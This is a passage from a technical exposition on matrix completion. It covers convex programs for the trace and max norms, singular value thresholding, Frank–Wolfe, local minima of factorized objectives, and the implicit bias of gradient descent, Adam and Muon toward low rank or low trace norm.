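such that the matrix with blocks A and X in its top half, and Xᵀ and B in its bottom half, has no negative eigenvalues

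A symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues exactly when it is some matrix times its own transpose. If the block matrix with diagonal blocks A and B and off-diagonal blocks X and Xᵀ meets this condition, we can split its factor into an upper part U and a lower part V, so that A = UUᵀ, B = VVᵀ and X = UVᵀ. Half the sum of the traces of A and B is then ½(‖U‖²_F + ‖V‖²_F), and its minimum for a given X is the trace norm of X. For the max-norm, the program instead minimises a single number t that no diagonal entry of A or B may exceed, because those entries are the squared row lengths of U and V. The program is especially useful for the max-norm, which has no formula in terms of the singular values.

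This program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value and one variable per observed cell. The dual maximises the sum of weights Q_ia, each between 0 and c, subject to the sparse matrix with entries Q_ia Y_ia having spectral norm at most 1. Srebro and colleagues use the dual solution to recover an optimal X for the version in which every observed label must have a margin of 1. The rank p of that X satisfies p(p + 1)/2 ≤ the number of observed cells, so 100,000 observations give a rank of at most 446, whatever the size of the table.

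General-purpose solvers handle these programs only at small sizes. In 2004 Srebro and colleagues fitted the ratings of the 100 most active users for the 100 most-rated films in a MovieLens data set. This took about 30 minutes with one loss and eight to nine hours with another. At every step, such solvers usually solve a linear system with one equation per constraint, so with 100,000 observations the system has 10 billion coefficients.

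Singular value thresholding can minimise half the squared error on the observed cells plus λ‖X‖_tr, where X is the table of predictions. Starting from any guess, each step fills the empty cells with the current predictions to give a full table Z. It then subtracts λ from every singular value of Z, setting those below λ to zero, and uses the result as the next guess. This shrinkage exactly minimises ½‖Z − X‖²_F + λ‖X‖_tr, which equals the original objective plus half the squared changes in the empty cells. It is therefore never below the original objective, and the two are equal at the old guess, so no step can raise the objective. Because the problem is convex, the procedure stops moving only at a global minimum.

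Srebro describes nearly the same procedure for a rank limit. It also fills the gaps and decomposes the full table, but it keeps the k largest singular values unchanged and drops the others. With this change, the procedure is no longer guaranteed to find a global minimum. Srebro found it effective in many cases, but in others it converged to a local minimum that was not global.

When the empty cell in the half-empty ratings table starts at 0, thresholding with λ = 1 moves it towards 1 and closes about a tenth of the remaining gap at each step. Shrinkage makes the known 5s settle at 4. With λ = 0.1, each step closes only a hundredth of the gap. The version that keeps one singular value moves the missing rating towards 25 instead, and near the end it closes only 1/676 of the gap per step.

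A step does not require a full decomposition of a dense table, because Z is the sum of a sparse matrix, which corrects the observed cells, and the current low-rank guess. Methods that find only the largest singular values only need to multiply Z by vectors. For a million by million table with 138 million observations and a guess of rank 10, each product takes about 160 million multiplications, compared with 10¹² for a dense table. The amount of computation grows if λ is small and many singular values remain nonzero.

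The Frank–Wolfe method needs only one pair of singular vectors per step. It works with a cap, ‖X‖_tr ≤ τ. The matrices within this cap are the weighted averages of rank-one matrices with trace norm τ. Let G be the gradient of the loss, a sparse matrix that is zero outside the observed cells. Among these rank-one matrices, the one that lowers the loss fastest, to first order, is −τpqᵀ, where p and q are the leading singular vectors of G. The new guess is a weighted average of the old one and this matrix, so it stays within the cap.

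For the half-empty table with τ = 10, the first such matrix has a squared error of 20.2 on the three known ratings, nearly all of it from predicting 5.5 where User 2 gave a 1. The second step, with the best weighting, mainly corrects that cell and lowers the error to 3.5. Progress then slows, with the remaining gap shrinking only in proportion to τ²/T after T steps. Each step can add one to the rank, so the method often holds many more rank-one pieces than the solution needs.

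| Method | Main work in one step | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| General semidefinite solver | a linear system with one equation per observation | about \|S\|² |
| Singular value thresholding | all singular values above λ | \|S\| + r(n + m) for a guess of rank r |
| Frank–Wolfe | one pair of singular vectors of a sparse matrix | \|S\| + T(n + m) after T steps |
| Gradient step on the factors | a few multiplications per observation and column | \|S\| + k(n + m) |

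### Poor local minima in the factors

The method in the last row of the table takes the least computation and is the usual choice for large matrices. The gradient is GV + λU with respect to U and GᵀU + λV with respect to V. One can also alternate between U and V, since with V fixed, each row of U is a separate small regression. But the objective is not convex in U and V together, so the method may stop before it reaches the best solution.

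Srebro gives a 2 by 2 example. The table has rows (1, 1.1) and (1, −1), the diagonal cells count more than the others, and k = 1. If the diagonal counts double, there are two local minima:

| Fit | Row 1 | Row 2 | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.68, 1.41 | −0.33, −0.68 | 2.27 |
| Poor local minimum | 0.65, −0.32 | 1.34, −0.66 | 2.61 |

Any continuous path from the second fit to the first must pass through an error of about 3.48. The table's singular values are 1.5 and 1.4, so two quite different directions fit almost equally well. With equal weights, the worse direction can be turned into the better one while the error falls throughout, so the second minimum disappears. The unequal weights create a ridge of higher error between the two directions.

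More minima can appear in larger tables. Gillis and Glineur's 3 by 3 example has 1s everywhere except for two 0s with weight 100. For k = 1, it has four local minima, each close to one of the four blocks of 1s that are not part of a larger block of 1s. Finding the best rank-1 fit is then close to searching through blocks, which is why the problem is hard. Srebro nevertheless reports that gradient methods with a long-range search for the step size were very effective at avoiding poor minima in his experiments.

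### What extra columns do

Adding columns and a norm penalty removes these minima. Let L be any smooth convex loss and consider the objective L(UVᵀ) + (λ/2)(‖U‖²_F + ‖V‖²_F). Suppose its gradient is zero at a point where the same column is zero in both U and V. Replacing the zero columns with tp and tq, where p and q are unit vectors and t is small, raises the penalty by λt² and changes the loss by about t² pᵀGq, where G is the gradient of L at UVᵀ. The most negative value of pᵀGq is minus the spectral norm of G, so if that norm exceeds λ, some choice of p and q lowers the objective and the point is not a local minimum.

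If the spectral norm of G is at most λ, the point is the global minimum, by three facts:

1. L is convex, so for any matrix Z, L(Z) is at least L(X) + ⟨G, Z⟩ − ⟨G, X⟩, where ⟨·,·⟩ is the sum of entrywise products.
2. ⟨G, Z⟩ is at least −λ‖Z‖_tr, because the spectral and trace norms are dual.
3. ⟨G, X⟩ = −λ‖U‖²_F = −λ‖X‖_tr, because the gradient is zero and the factors are balanced.

Together they give L(Z) + λ‖Z‖_tr ≥ L(X) + λ‖X‖_tr for every Z.

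Now let k = n, with n ≤ m. If the factors have a spare column, perhaps after a rotation, the argument above applies. Otherwise U is an invertible n by n matrix, and the two gradient equations combine to GGᵀU = λ²U, so GGᵀ is λ² times the identity and the spectral norm of G is exactly λ. So with full-size factors, every local minimum is global for any pattern of observed cells, and every other point with zero gradient has a direction of downward curvature. *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023) gives the same description and adds that gradient descent then reaches a global minimum with probability 1.

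In the 2 by 2 example, with the loss taken as half the weighted squared error and λ close to zero, the spectral norm of G at the poor minimum is about 1.76, so adding a second column immediately lowers the objective. With k = 1 a second column is not allowed, and the poor minimum remains a local minimum under a small penalty.

Replacing a large matrix by its factors in this way is known as the Burer–Monteiro method, and the practical question is how small k can be. In Srebro's example with a small λ, the trace-norm solution has rank 2, and k = 1 is too small. Ouyang and colleagues give the condition k > r(κ − 1)²/4, where r is the rank of the solution and κ is the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. Under this condition, k = r is enough when κ is below 3. Srebro's weights give κ = 2, so k = 1 is enough once λ is large enough for the trace-norm solution to have rank 1. The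 condition does not cover matrix completion.

Full-size factors are impractical for a million by million table because they would hold twice as many numbers as the table. But the proof gives an optimality test that works at any k. After a search with a moderate k reaches a point where the gradient is zero, we compute the largest singular value of the sparse matrix G. If it is at most λ, the solution is optimal. If not, the corresponding singular vectors are the best new columns to add, and finding them is the same calculation as a Frank–Wolfe step.

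Under a rank limit, k controls capacity, so going from k = 1 to k = 2 in the example changes both the answer and the amount of data needed. Under a norm penalty, λ controls capacity instead. Raising k beyond the solution's rank then leaves the best X unchanged. It takes more memory and time, but makes the search less likely to get stuck at a poor local minimum.

### When a rank limit is enough

A rank limit can work without a penalty if the data really come from a low-rank matrix and the measurements are good. The simplest case is a symmetric matrix X₀ with no negative eigenvalues and known rank r, which we fit by UUᵀ with k = r and no noise. Let E = UUᵀ − X₀ be the error at a local minimum, let U₀ be the factor of X₀ closest to U, and let D = U₀ − U. Because the gradient is zero, the curvature of the squared error along D is ‖𝒜(DDᵀ)‖² − 3‖𝒜(E)‖², up to a constant factor, where 𝒜 again computes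 the measurements. This curvature cannot be negative at a local minimum.

For this choice of U₀, ‖DDᵀ‖²_F is at most 2‖E‖²_F. If the restricted isometry constant δ_2r is below 1/10, measuring changes the lengths of DDᵀ and E by less than 10%. The curvature is then at most 2 × 1.1² − 3 × 0.9² = −0.01 times ‖E‖²_F, which is negative unless E is zero, so every local minimum recovers X₀. Bhojanapalli, Neyshabur and Srebro proved a result of this kind in 2016. The condition is weaker than the one Recht and colleagues used for the trace norm, which required δ_5r to be below 1/10, although both are only sufficient.

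For matrix completion, Ge, Lee and Ma proved in the same year that a similar search has no poor local minima when the positions are random and X₀ is incoherent, symmetric and without negative eigenvalues. They had to add a penalty on rows with very large norms, and the number of observations they need per row grows as a power of the rank. This is consistent with NP-hardness because the result excludes adversarial positions and tables that are far from low rank. In practice one rarely knows r exactly, and these theorems do not cover a search with the wrong k.

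### Rank falls but does not rise

When the product has three or more matrices, adding columns no longer removes the poor minima, because weight decay then corresponds to a non-convex penalty. Local minima of many ranks can coexist. Minima whose rank is too low cannot fit the known entries, and Wang and Jacot avoid them by starting with very weak decay. Plain gradient descent can also get stuck at minima whose rank is too high, which fit the known entries but predict the missing ones badly.

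Stochastic gradient descent can leave local minima. Each step uses one randomly chosen known entry, so the weights keep changing even at a local minimum. For each r, Wang and Jacot define a region that contains all the local minima of rank r or less and none of higher rank. They prove that training never leaves this region once it enters, if the weight decay and learning rate are small enough, and that for every r ≥ 1, training from any starting point eventually enters it.

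The one-way behaviour has the same cause as the local minimum at the zero product. With three or more matrices, as a singular value approaches zero, the gradient from the data-fitting loss fades faster than the gradient from weight decay, so the value keeps shrinking. With two matrices, both gradients fade at the same rate, and a singular value near zero grows back if the data support its direction strongly enough.

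Training enters the region by chance, when the random picks all fall in the same r columns of the table for long enough that the weights for the other columns decay to almost nothing. The proof shows that the chance of this is at least (r/m)^T, where m is the smaller side of the table and T is roughly 1/(learning rate × decay strength). For a 2 by 2 table with a learning rate of 0.2 and a decay strength of 0.1, T is about 50, and the bound for r = 1 is about 10⁻¹⁵.

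The jumps in the experiments came much sooner than that. With these settings, a product of three matrices with inner dimension 100 fell to rank 1 at around step 2,000. Wang and Jacot also copied the matrices at various times during training and trained the copies with far weaker decay to fit the known entries closely. Only the copies made after the jump predicted the missing entry correctly. On a harder version of the problem, all five products of four matrices jumped within 5,000 steps, but none of the five products of three did.

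These are 2 by 2 tables, and Wang and Jacot warn that on other tables the average wait for a jump "can easily be absurdly large". Their proof also requires picking entries with replacement, but in practice people shuffle the data and use every entry once per pass, which leaves much less room for a long run of lucky picks. The process also does not stop at the right rank, so if strong decay continues for too long, the rank falls below what the data require. By the same theorem, noise alone will not bring it back.

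## What gradient descent prefers when neither is limited

Suppose we set k = n, drop the weight-decay penalty and train U and V by gradient descent, starting with their entries close to zero. If some entries of the target matrix are missing, infinitely many choices of X fit the known ones exactly. Training ends at one of these, often one that predicts the missing entries well. This preference is an implicit bias because it comes from the algorithm and not from a constraint or a penalty.

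The bias comes from training the factors U and V instead of X itself. If gradient descent adjusts X directly, an unobserved entry has no effect on the loss, so its gradient is zero and it never changes. If X starts at zero, the missing rating in the table (5 and a gap for User 1, 1 and 5 for User 2) stays at 0. When we train the factors, the rows of U and V that predict the missing rating also have to reproduce known ratings, so fitting those ratings changes the prediction too.

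### The trace-norm conjecture

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, fitted 50 by 50 matrices to measurements, each a random weighted sum of the target matrix's entries. They used symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues, written as X = UUᵀ with a 50 by 50 factor U. With 300 measurements of a rank-2 matrix, gradient descent on U from small initial values recovered the matrix well, although U had 2,500 free entries. Gradient descent on X also fitted every measurement but recovered the matrix much less well. With only 25 measurements, too few for recovery, gradient descent on U still found a solution with low trace norm.

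They conjectured that this holds in general when any full-rank starting matrix is multiplied by a small number α and trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under the conjecture, if the final matrix approaches a limit as α goes to zero, and the limit fits the measurements, then no other fit has a smaller trace norm. The conjecture also covers UVᵀ, because we can stack U and V into one taller factor.

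The conjecture is natural because gradient flow from a tiny start keeps the factors nearly balanced, as they are under weight decay. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to X. Gradient flow changes U at the rate −GV and V at the rate −GᵀU, so UᵀU and VᵀV change at the same rate and their difference stays constant. With a tiny start, that difference is nearly zero throughout. Balanced factors have the smallest total squared norm of any pair with the same product. For the conjecture to hold, the product must also have the least trace norm of all fits.

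Gunasekar and colleagues proved this when the measurement matrices commute, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Symmetric matrices that commute share a set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Starting from X = αI, training only rescales X along these directions, and the j-th eigenvalue of X is αe^(2s_j), where s_j is the j-th eigenvalue of a weighted combination S of the measurement matrices. If that eigenvalue of X ends at a positive number, 2s_j must be close to ln(1/α), whereas if it ends at zero, 2s_j can be smaller but not appreciably larger. So as α shrinks, the matrix Z = 2S/ln(1/α) approaches a matrix whose eigenvalues are 1 along the directions where X ends positive and at most 1 along the others. A combination of measurement matrices with this property is a certificate that X has the least trace norm.

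For example, with the single measurement 2X₁₁ + X₂₂ = 2 from earlier, the two diagonal entries grow as αe^(4s) and αe^(2s), so X₂₂ is always √(αX₁₁). With α = 10⁻⁶, training ends near diag(1, 0.001). This is close to diag(1, 0), the fit with the least trace norm, and far from diag(0, 2), the other diagonal fit of rank 1.

The proof uses nothing about how the errors change over time, so it also covers training on a few measurements at a time. It needs infinitely small steps, because matrices of this form lie on a curved surface and a finite step leaves it. The larger limitation is that the proof barely applies to matrix completion. The measurement matrices for two known entries in the same row or column do not commute, so the proof holds only if no two known entries share a row or a column.

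For other problems, the 2017 evidence was numerical. In 3 by 3 symmetric tables with four known entries, Gunasekar and colleagues tried all 15 patterns of positions and 10,000 combinations of values for each, keeping only those that some matrix without negative eigenvalues could complete. From small starting values, nearly every run ended close to the least trace norm. The counterexamples others found later are 4 by 4 in this symmetric form. On the MovieLens film ratings, training the factors gave a trace norm of 8,876, compared with 20,912 for training X directly and a minimum of 8,391. The test error from training the factors was 0.263, slightly lower than the 0.288 of the least-trace-norm fit, which suggests that something other than the trace norm was helping.

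### Why singular values grow one after another

The growth of the singular values explains much of what the conjecture misses. Suppose first that every entry of Y is known, and start with the columns of U and V along Y's singular vectors, all of length √α. Each singular value of Y then evolves on its own. Let u and v be the lengths of the matching columns, with s = uv. The loss ½(σ − uv)² changes u at the rate (σ − uv)v and v at the rate (σ − uv)u. Since u = v, the singular value s of the fit changes at the rate

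2s(σ − s)

While s is small, ds/dt is about 2σs, so s grows exponentially at a rate proportional to σ, the singular value it converges to. It reaches σ/2 at about t = ln(σ/α)/(2σ). For Y = diag(5, 2, 0.5) and α = 10⁻⁶, these times are 1.5, 3.6 and 13.1.

| Time | Training the factors | Training X directly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.95, 0.003, 0.000007 | 4.32, 1.73, 0.43 |
| 6 | 5.00, 2.00, 0.0004 | 4.99, 2.00, 0.50 |
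| 20 | 5.00, 2.00, 0.50 | 5.00, 2.00, 0.50 |

As it approaches Y, the product of the factors passes close to Y's best rank-1 fit and then its best rank-2 fit. Training the matrix directly moves all three singular values in fixed proportion. The separate stages depend on a small initialisation. With α = 0.1, the stages overlap. The singular values reach half their targets at times 0.4, 0.7 and 1.4, and the third is already at a third of its target when the second is at half.

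When every entry of Y is known, both methods end at Y and differ only in the path they take. If some entries are missing, the path also affects which matrix they end at, because training can stop as soon as the known entries fit.

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, extended the growth law to any smooth loss and to a product of L matrices that starts balanced. A singular value σ with singular vectors p and q changes at the rate

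−L σ^(2 − 2/L) pᵀGq

The exponent is 0 for L = 1, where X is trained directly. It is 1 for L = 2 and 4/3 for L = 3, and it approaches 2 as L grows. Under the same pull from the data, a singular value of 1 therefore grows 1,000 times as fast as one of 0.001 with two matrices, and 10,000 times as fast with three.

This makes a product of three matrices much less sensitive to the size of the starting values. Suppose two directions have pulls (−pᵀGq) of 5 and 4, and both singular values start at 10⁻⁶. When the first singular value reaches 1, the second is at 0.063 with two matrices and 0.0001 with three. With three matrices, if the pulls never changed, the second would stay below 0.00013 however large the first grew.

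### The case for low rank

When many entries of a matrix are known, the completion with the least trace norm is usually the true low-rank matrix, so any method that recovers the true matrix agrees with the conjecture. Arora and colleagues therefore tested the conjecture by completing random 100 by 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 from varying numbers of entries. With many entries, products of two, three and four matrices all approached the least-trace-norm solution. With few entries, the products had a higher trace norm and a lower effective rank than that solution, and they reconstructed the missing entries better. Products of three or four matrices did better than products of two. Starting closer to zero lowered the effective rank for two matrices and made no visible difference for three.

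They also looked back at the 2017 experiments and found that the runs ending noticeably above the least trace norm were again those with few measurements. In their view, a proof of the conjecture for measurements that satisfy restricted isometry doesn't settle the matter, because in that case the matrix with the least trace norm also has the least rank.

Arora and colleagues proved that, for commuting measurements, gradient flow from a small multiple of the identity reaches a least-trace-norm solution at every depth. Weight decay on L matrices gives a different penalty on their product, the sum of σ^(2/L). Suppose we observe only the diagonal of a 3 by 3 matrix, and it is 1, 1, 0. Training ends at diag(1, 1, 0). Adding ε to the two cells that link the first two rows and columns still fits the observations, and changes the nonzero singular values from 1 and 1 to 1 + ε and 1 − ε. That lowers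 the sum of σ^(2/3), the penalty for three matrices, and at ε = 1 the rank falls to 1, but gradient flow doesn't go there. So the implicit bias of a deep product differs from that of weight decay on the same product, and in this example it doesn't favour the least rank either.

### A table on which every norm grows without limit

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a 2 by 2 table on which rank and every norm pull in opposite directions:

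| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ? | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

This is the table that has no closest rank-1 fit, with its columns swapped. Write x for the missing entry. Every exact fit has determinant −1 and therefore rank 2. The trace norm, √(x² + 4), is smallest at x = 0, but the smaller singular value is about 1/x when x is large, so the matrix gets closer to rank 1 as x grows.

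The growth law decides what training does. A singular value that changes at a rate proportional to its own size, or to a higher power of it, cannot reach zero in finite time. The determinant of X therefore keeps the sign it had at the start. Suppose that sign is positive. Then at every moment X₁₁X₂₂ > X₁₂X₂₁. Let the loss be ½ times the sum of the squared errors, and let e = √(2 × loss), so that each known entry is off by at most e. Once e is below 1, the right-hand side is at least (1 − e)² and X₂₂ is at most e in size, which gives

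|X₁₁| > (1 − e)²/e

| Loss | Missing entry is at least | Distance to a rank-1 matrix is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 69 | 0.042 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 705 | 0.0042 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 7,069 | 0.00042 |

As the loss goes to zero, the missing entry goes to infinity, and so does every norm, because any norm is at least a positive constant times the size of the largest entry. Scaling down the initial matrix doesn't prevent this, because multiplying a matrix by a positive number doesn't change the sign of its determinant. Under the usual random initialisations, the determinant is positive with probability one half, since flipping the sign of one row flips the sign of the determinant. Razin and Cohen proved that the loss goes to zero for two matrices that start from a scaled identity, and in experiments with other initialisations and depths they saw the missing entry grow as the loss fell.

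The effect does not require an entry of exactly 0, and it fades gradually when the 0 is replaced by a small number ε. The bound on the missing entry then tends to a constant near 1/|ε|, while minimising the trace norm sets that entry to ε. For ε = 0.01, the bound tends to about 100 and the minimum-trace-norm value is 0.01.

The same theorem covers the half-empty ratings table, which has 5s where Razin and Cohen have 1s and a 1 where they have ε. An exact fit with missing rating x has determinant 25 − x. If the starting matrix has a negative determinant, gradient flow can reach an exact fit only with x at 25 or more, whereas the exact fit with the least trace norm has x = 1. So for half of all balanced starting points, whatever their size, gradient flow cannot reach the least-trace-norm fit.

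### Greedy low-rank learning

Li and colleagues describe the whole path for a very small start. They prove that, in its first stage, gradient flow on two factors follows the same path as an algorithm they call greedy low-rank learning:

1. Start from the zero matrix.
2. Find the direction in which a small rank-one addition lowers the loss fastest, and add a tiny column along it to the factors.
3. Train the factors with this number of columns until the gradient is zero.
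4. If the result minimises the loss over all matrices, stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

The new column is the one that the optimality test for factored problems would add, but here no explicit step adds it. The full-size factors already contain a tiny amount of every direction, and near a stationary point these amounts grow exponentially at different rates. The fastest outgrows the rest before any is large enough to matter. Gradient flow stays near each stationary point for longer when the initialisation is smaller.

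For the first stage, Li and colleagues assume only that one direction grows strictly faster than the others. If the rank-1 matrix reached at the end of this stage fits the data, gradient flow also converges to it as the initialisation shrinks to zero. For later stages, they assume that the path approaches each stationary point in a suitable way. To support the equivalence, they completed a 20 by 20 matrix of rank 3 from 30% of its entries and found that the path of gradient descent moved closer to the greedy path as the initialisation shrank.

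This is a second refutation of the conjecture. In the 4 by 4 problem with entries of 1 and 100, gradient flow from an infinitely small start reaches the rank-1 completion rather than the one with the least trace norm. The half-empty ratings table behaves the same way. At zero, the loss falls fastest in the direction of the table with a 0 in the gap, which has singular values 5.5 and 4.5. The rank-1 path then leads to the one-factor answer, 25, and random starts of either sign end closer to 25 as they get smaller.

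But both examples depend on the start being infinitely small. In the ratings table, if both singular values of X start at α, the slower one has reached about α^0.18 when the faster one reaches 1. Keeping the slower one to 0.01 at that point requires an α of about 10⁻¹¹, and it continues to grow as the faster one rises to 26. In the 4 by 4 problem, the two fastest pulls are 100.5 and 99.5, which differ by 1%. If the pulls kept the values they have at zero, keeping the slower direction to 1% of the faster one would take a start of about 10⁻²⁰⁰. From 10⁻⁶, the slower direction would have reached 83 by the time the faster one reached 100. So the counterexample settles the conjecture as stated, but we can infer little from it about what a computer would find when training two factors on that table.

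With three factors, the same calculation starting from 10⁻⁶ leaves the slower direction at 0.6 when the faster one reaches 100. This agrees with Li and colleagues' result that convergence to the greedy path depends much more weakly on the size of the initialisation in deeper factorisations. Their proof for three or more matrices covers the early part of training from a scaled identity matrix.

### How the known entries connect

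By 2020 there were proofs of a least trace norm in some problems and a low rank in others. Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, traced the difference to the pattern of known entries. Draw a point for every row and every column, and a line between a row and a column whenever their shared entry is known. The pattern is connected if one can walk along the lines from any point to any other. Three 3 by 3 tables, each with one more known entry than the last, show the effect:

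| Known entries, row by row | Pattern | Where training from a small start ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 ? / 3 ? ? / ? ? 5 | two groups, one with a gap | neither the least rank nor the least trace norm |
| 1 2 ? / 3 4 ? / ? ? 5 | two groups, both complete | the least trace norm, but not the least rank |
| 1 2 ? / 3 4 ? / 6 ? 5 | connected | the least rank (2), but not the least trace norm |

The first two results occur because the gradient for a row involves only the columns in which that row has a known entry, so separate groups train independently. Each group starts from its own random directions, and training does not align one group's directions with the other's.

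In the table with two complete groups, each group's factors stay balanced, by the argument given above for the whole, so their size ends up equal to the trace norm of the group's own block. This is 5.8 for the block with entries 1 to 4 and 5 for the single entry, 10.8 in total. No completion of the table can have a smaller trace norm than the sum over its two diagonal blocks, so training has found the minimum. Some completions with this trace norm have rank 2. In these, the factor rows for the 5 lie in the plane spanned by the other group's rows. With three columns in each factor, a random direction almost never lies in that plane, so the rank is 3.

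In the table with a gap, gradient descent completes the connected group of 1, 2 and 3 as a rank-1 block, which puts a 6 in its gap. Minimising the trace norm would put a 1 there. The 5 adds a second direction, so the completed table has rank 2 and a trace norm of about 12.1, even though one other completion has rank 1 and another has trace norm 10.

Bai and colleagues tested every pattern of known positions in 3 by 3 tables and found that training reached the lowest possible rank for connected patterns but not for disconnected ones. In 10 by 10 tables of rank 1 with 19 known entries, the fewest that can determine such a table, the error was small for two connected patterns and large for a disconnected one. The initial values had to be very small here too. In a 4 by 4 table with one missing entry, which has rank 3 only if that entry is 1.2, larger initial values nearly always gave rank 4,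 and the fourth singular value shrank steadily with the initial values.

The evidence for the least-trace-norm half of this finding is stronger than for the least-rank half. Bai and colleagues proved the least-trace-norm result for disconnected patterns with complete groups, assuming that the solutions reached from ever smaller starting values have a limit and that this limit fits the known entries. For connected patterns, they proved least rank only on the condition that training finds the best-fitting matrix at every rank along the way. That is a strong condition, since fitting under a rank limit is NP-hard in general. They also assume that the known entries are not zero, which excludes Razin and Cohen's table, where the pattern is connected, every exact fit has rank 2, and training does not converge to a finite matrix.

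### Noise

Real tables are only approximately low-rank because they contain noise. In *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, Wang and Chou (2026) asked whether training still passes through low-rank stages when noise is present. In their setting, the learner sees the whole symmetric matrix with symmetric noise added, and trains a product of two or more factors starting from a scaled identity matrix.

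They derive conditions for a stage of rank r to exist without noise. The r-th eigenvalue must exceed the next one, and the starting values and step size must be small enough for the gap between these eigenvalues. In their example, the eigenvalues are 10, 5 and 1, both factors start at 0.01 times the identity, and the step size is 0.005. By the growth law, the three eigenvalues appear in the product after about 115, 216 and 921 steps, so the product stays close to rank 2 for about 700 steps.

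A low-rank stage remains when there is noise E, but its beginning and end shift by amounts bounded in terms of the noise's spectral norm, ‖E‖. During the stage of rank r, the effective rank (the trace norm divided by the spectral norm) differs from that of the noiseless rank-r approximation by at most 2r‖E‖/σ₁, plus terms that are small when the initialisation is small. If ‖E‖ is 0.1 in the example, the difference during the rank-2 stage is at most 0.04, apart from those terms.

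Since the whole matrix is observed, the result describes a period during training, not which of many possible fits training reaches. If training continues, it fits the noise as well. Anyone using this bias would therefore have to decide when to stop, which plays much the same role as choosing a rank.

### Rank, trace norm or the order of growth

With enough well-spread measurements of a low-rank matrix, it hardly matters whether gradient descent prefers low rank or low trace norm, because the same fit minimises both. Least trace norm alone correctly describes its preference when the measurements commute or when the known entries form separate complete blocks. Data rarely meet either condition. For example, if most users in a ratings table have rated the same popular film, the known entries are close to forming one connected group instead of separate blocks.

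When the observed entries form a connected pattern but are too few for trace-norm minimisation to recover the matrix, low rank describes the result of gradient descent better than low trace norm does. This holds when the data are nearly noiseless and the initialisation is small enough to keep the stages of training separate. How small it must be depends on the data, and a factorisation with two factors needs a far smaller initialisation than one with three.

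Noise also weakens "least rank" as a description. By a count of degrees of freedom, matching 100,000 noisy ratings exactly in a table of 943 users and 1,682 films generally takes a rank of at least 39, and at that rank the fit has absorbed the noise. The remaining bias is that strong directions enter before weak ones. This order of growth seems the most dependable of the three accounts. It follows from the equations of training, predicts the low-rank outcomes where they occur, and also gives the outcomes in the disconnected tables when applied to each connected group separately. Unlike a norm or a rank, however, an order of growth cannot be plugged into the bounds on prediction error, at least not directly.

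### Adam, Muon and other optimisers

Everything so far assumes plain gradient descent. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, compared nine optimisers on recovering a 40 by 40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 Gaussian measurements, twice the matrix's degrees of freedom. The factors had no penalty, and each optimiser ran until it fitted the measurements, with several step sizes and three random starts.

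Singh classified the optimisers in advance by whether they respect a symmetry. Multiplying U and V by the same rotation leaves UVᵀ unchanged. If we rotate the starting U and V in this way, gradient descent follows a rotated path and ends at the same product. Adam and its variant AdamW do not, because they rescale each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, which depends on the coordinate system in which U and V are written.

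Four rules respect the symmetry. They are gradient descent, a variant of Adam with one shared scale for all weights, Shampoo, and Muon, which replaces every nonzero singular value of the update by 1. On this problem their relative errors were at most 0.313 in any run. The five that work weight by weight, including Adam and RMSProp, had errors of at least 0.337. To find out why Adam does badly, Singh changed only how widely it shares its scales:

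| Scale of the steps | Relative error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| One per weight (Adam) | 0.570 | 14.5 |
| One per row of each factor | 0.461 | 9.0 |
| One for all weights | 0.201 | 5.4 |

Sharing Adam's scale across each row restores the symmetry but closes only about 30% of the gap in error. The rest comes from how the directions grow. Gradient descent changes a direction in proportion to its current size, whereas Adam's rescaling gives large steps to weights with small gradients, so the weak directions catch up. This rescaling also makes Adam fast, and the version with one shared scale needed about eight times as many steps.

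Symmetry alone doesn't decide the outcome. Shampoo with a fixed damping setting did worse than Adam at four of five matrix sizes up to 256, and a sign-based rule without the symmetry recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its step size shrank slowly enough. Muon is an exception to the sequential-growth account, because it grows strong and weak directions at the same rate and yet recovered the rank-3 matrix better than gradient descent did. In further experiments it also did better than minimising the trace norm. Muon lost its advantage when Singh added a dense tail of small singular values to the true matrix, and gradient descent was better once the tail held more than about 4% of the total sum of squares. Adam was worst at every tail size that Singh plotted.

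Adam and gradient descent still find different matrices when the steps are small. Singh also filled in missing entries of four hyperspectral images, which are tables with a row for each pixel and a column for each wavelength band. As the step size fell by a factor of 1,000, the shared-scale version of Adam moved steadily closer to the matrix that gradient descent finds. Standard Adam stopped hundreds of times further from that matrix than two gradient descent runs with different step sizes were from each other. A small learning rate is therefore not enough to make a result proved for gradient flow apply to Adam.

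### Flat minima and the trace norm

The size of the steps can bring the trace norm back. How sharply the loss curves around an exact fit depends on the factors. Take half the squared error on the known entries as the loss, and add up its second derivatives with respect to all the weights, a sum known as the trace of the Hessian. The prediction U_i · V_a changes at the rate V_a when we move U_i, and at the rate U_i when we move V_a. At an exact fit, the trace is therefore

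the sum of |U_i|² + |V_a|² over the known cells (i, a)

In matrix completion, the trace of the Hessian at an exact fit X = UVᵀ is proportional to a weighted sum of the squared row norms of U and V. The weight of each row is the number of known entries in the corresponding row or column of X. The minimum of this sum over all factorisations of X is a constant times the weighted trace norm of X, with the sample frequencies as weights. The flattest exact fit, as measured by the Hessian trace, is therefore the one with the least weighted trace norm. If the known entries are spread evenly over the rows and columns, this is also the fit with the least ordinary trace norm. For Gaussian measurements of a square matrix, the Hessian trace is on average proportional to ‖U‖²_F + ‖V‖²_F, so minimising it also leads to the ordinary trace norm.

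In the half-empty ratings table, the flattest fit puts a 2 in the gap and has a Hessian trace of 28.3. Gradient descent from a tiny initialisation ends at a much sharper minimum, the rank-1 fit, which puts 25 in the gap and has a trace of 54.

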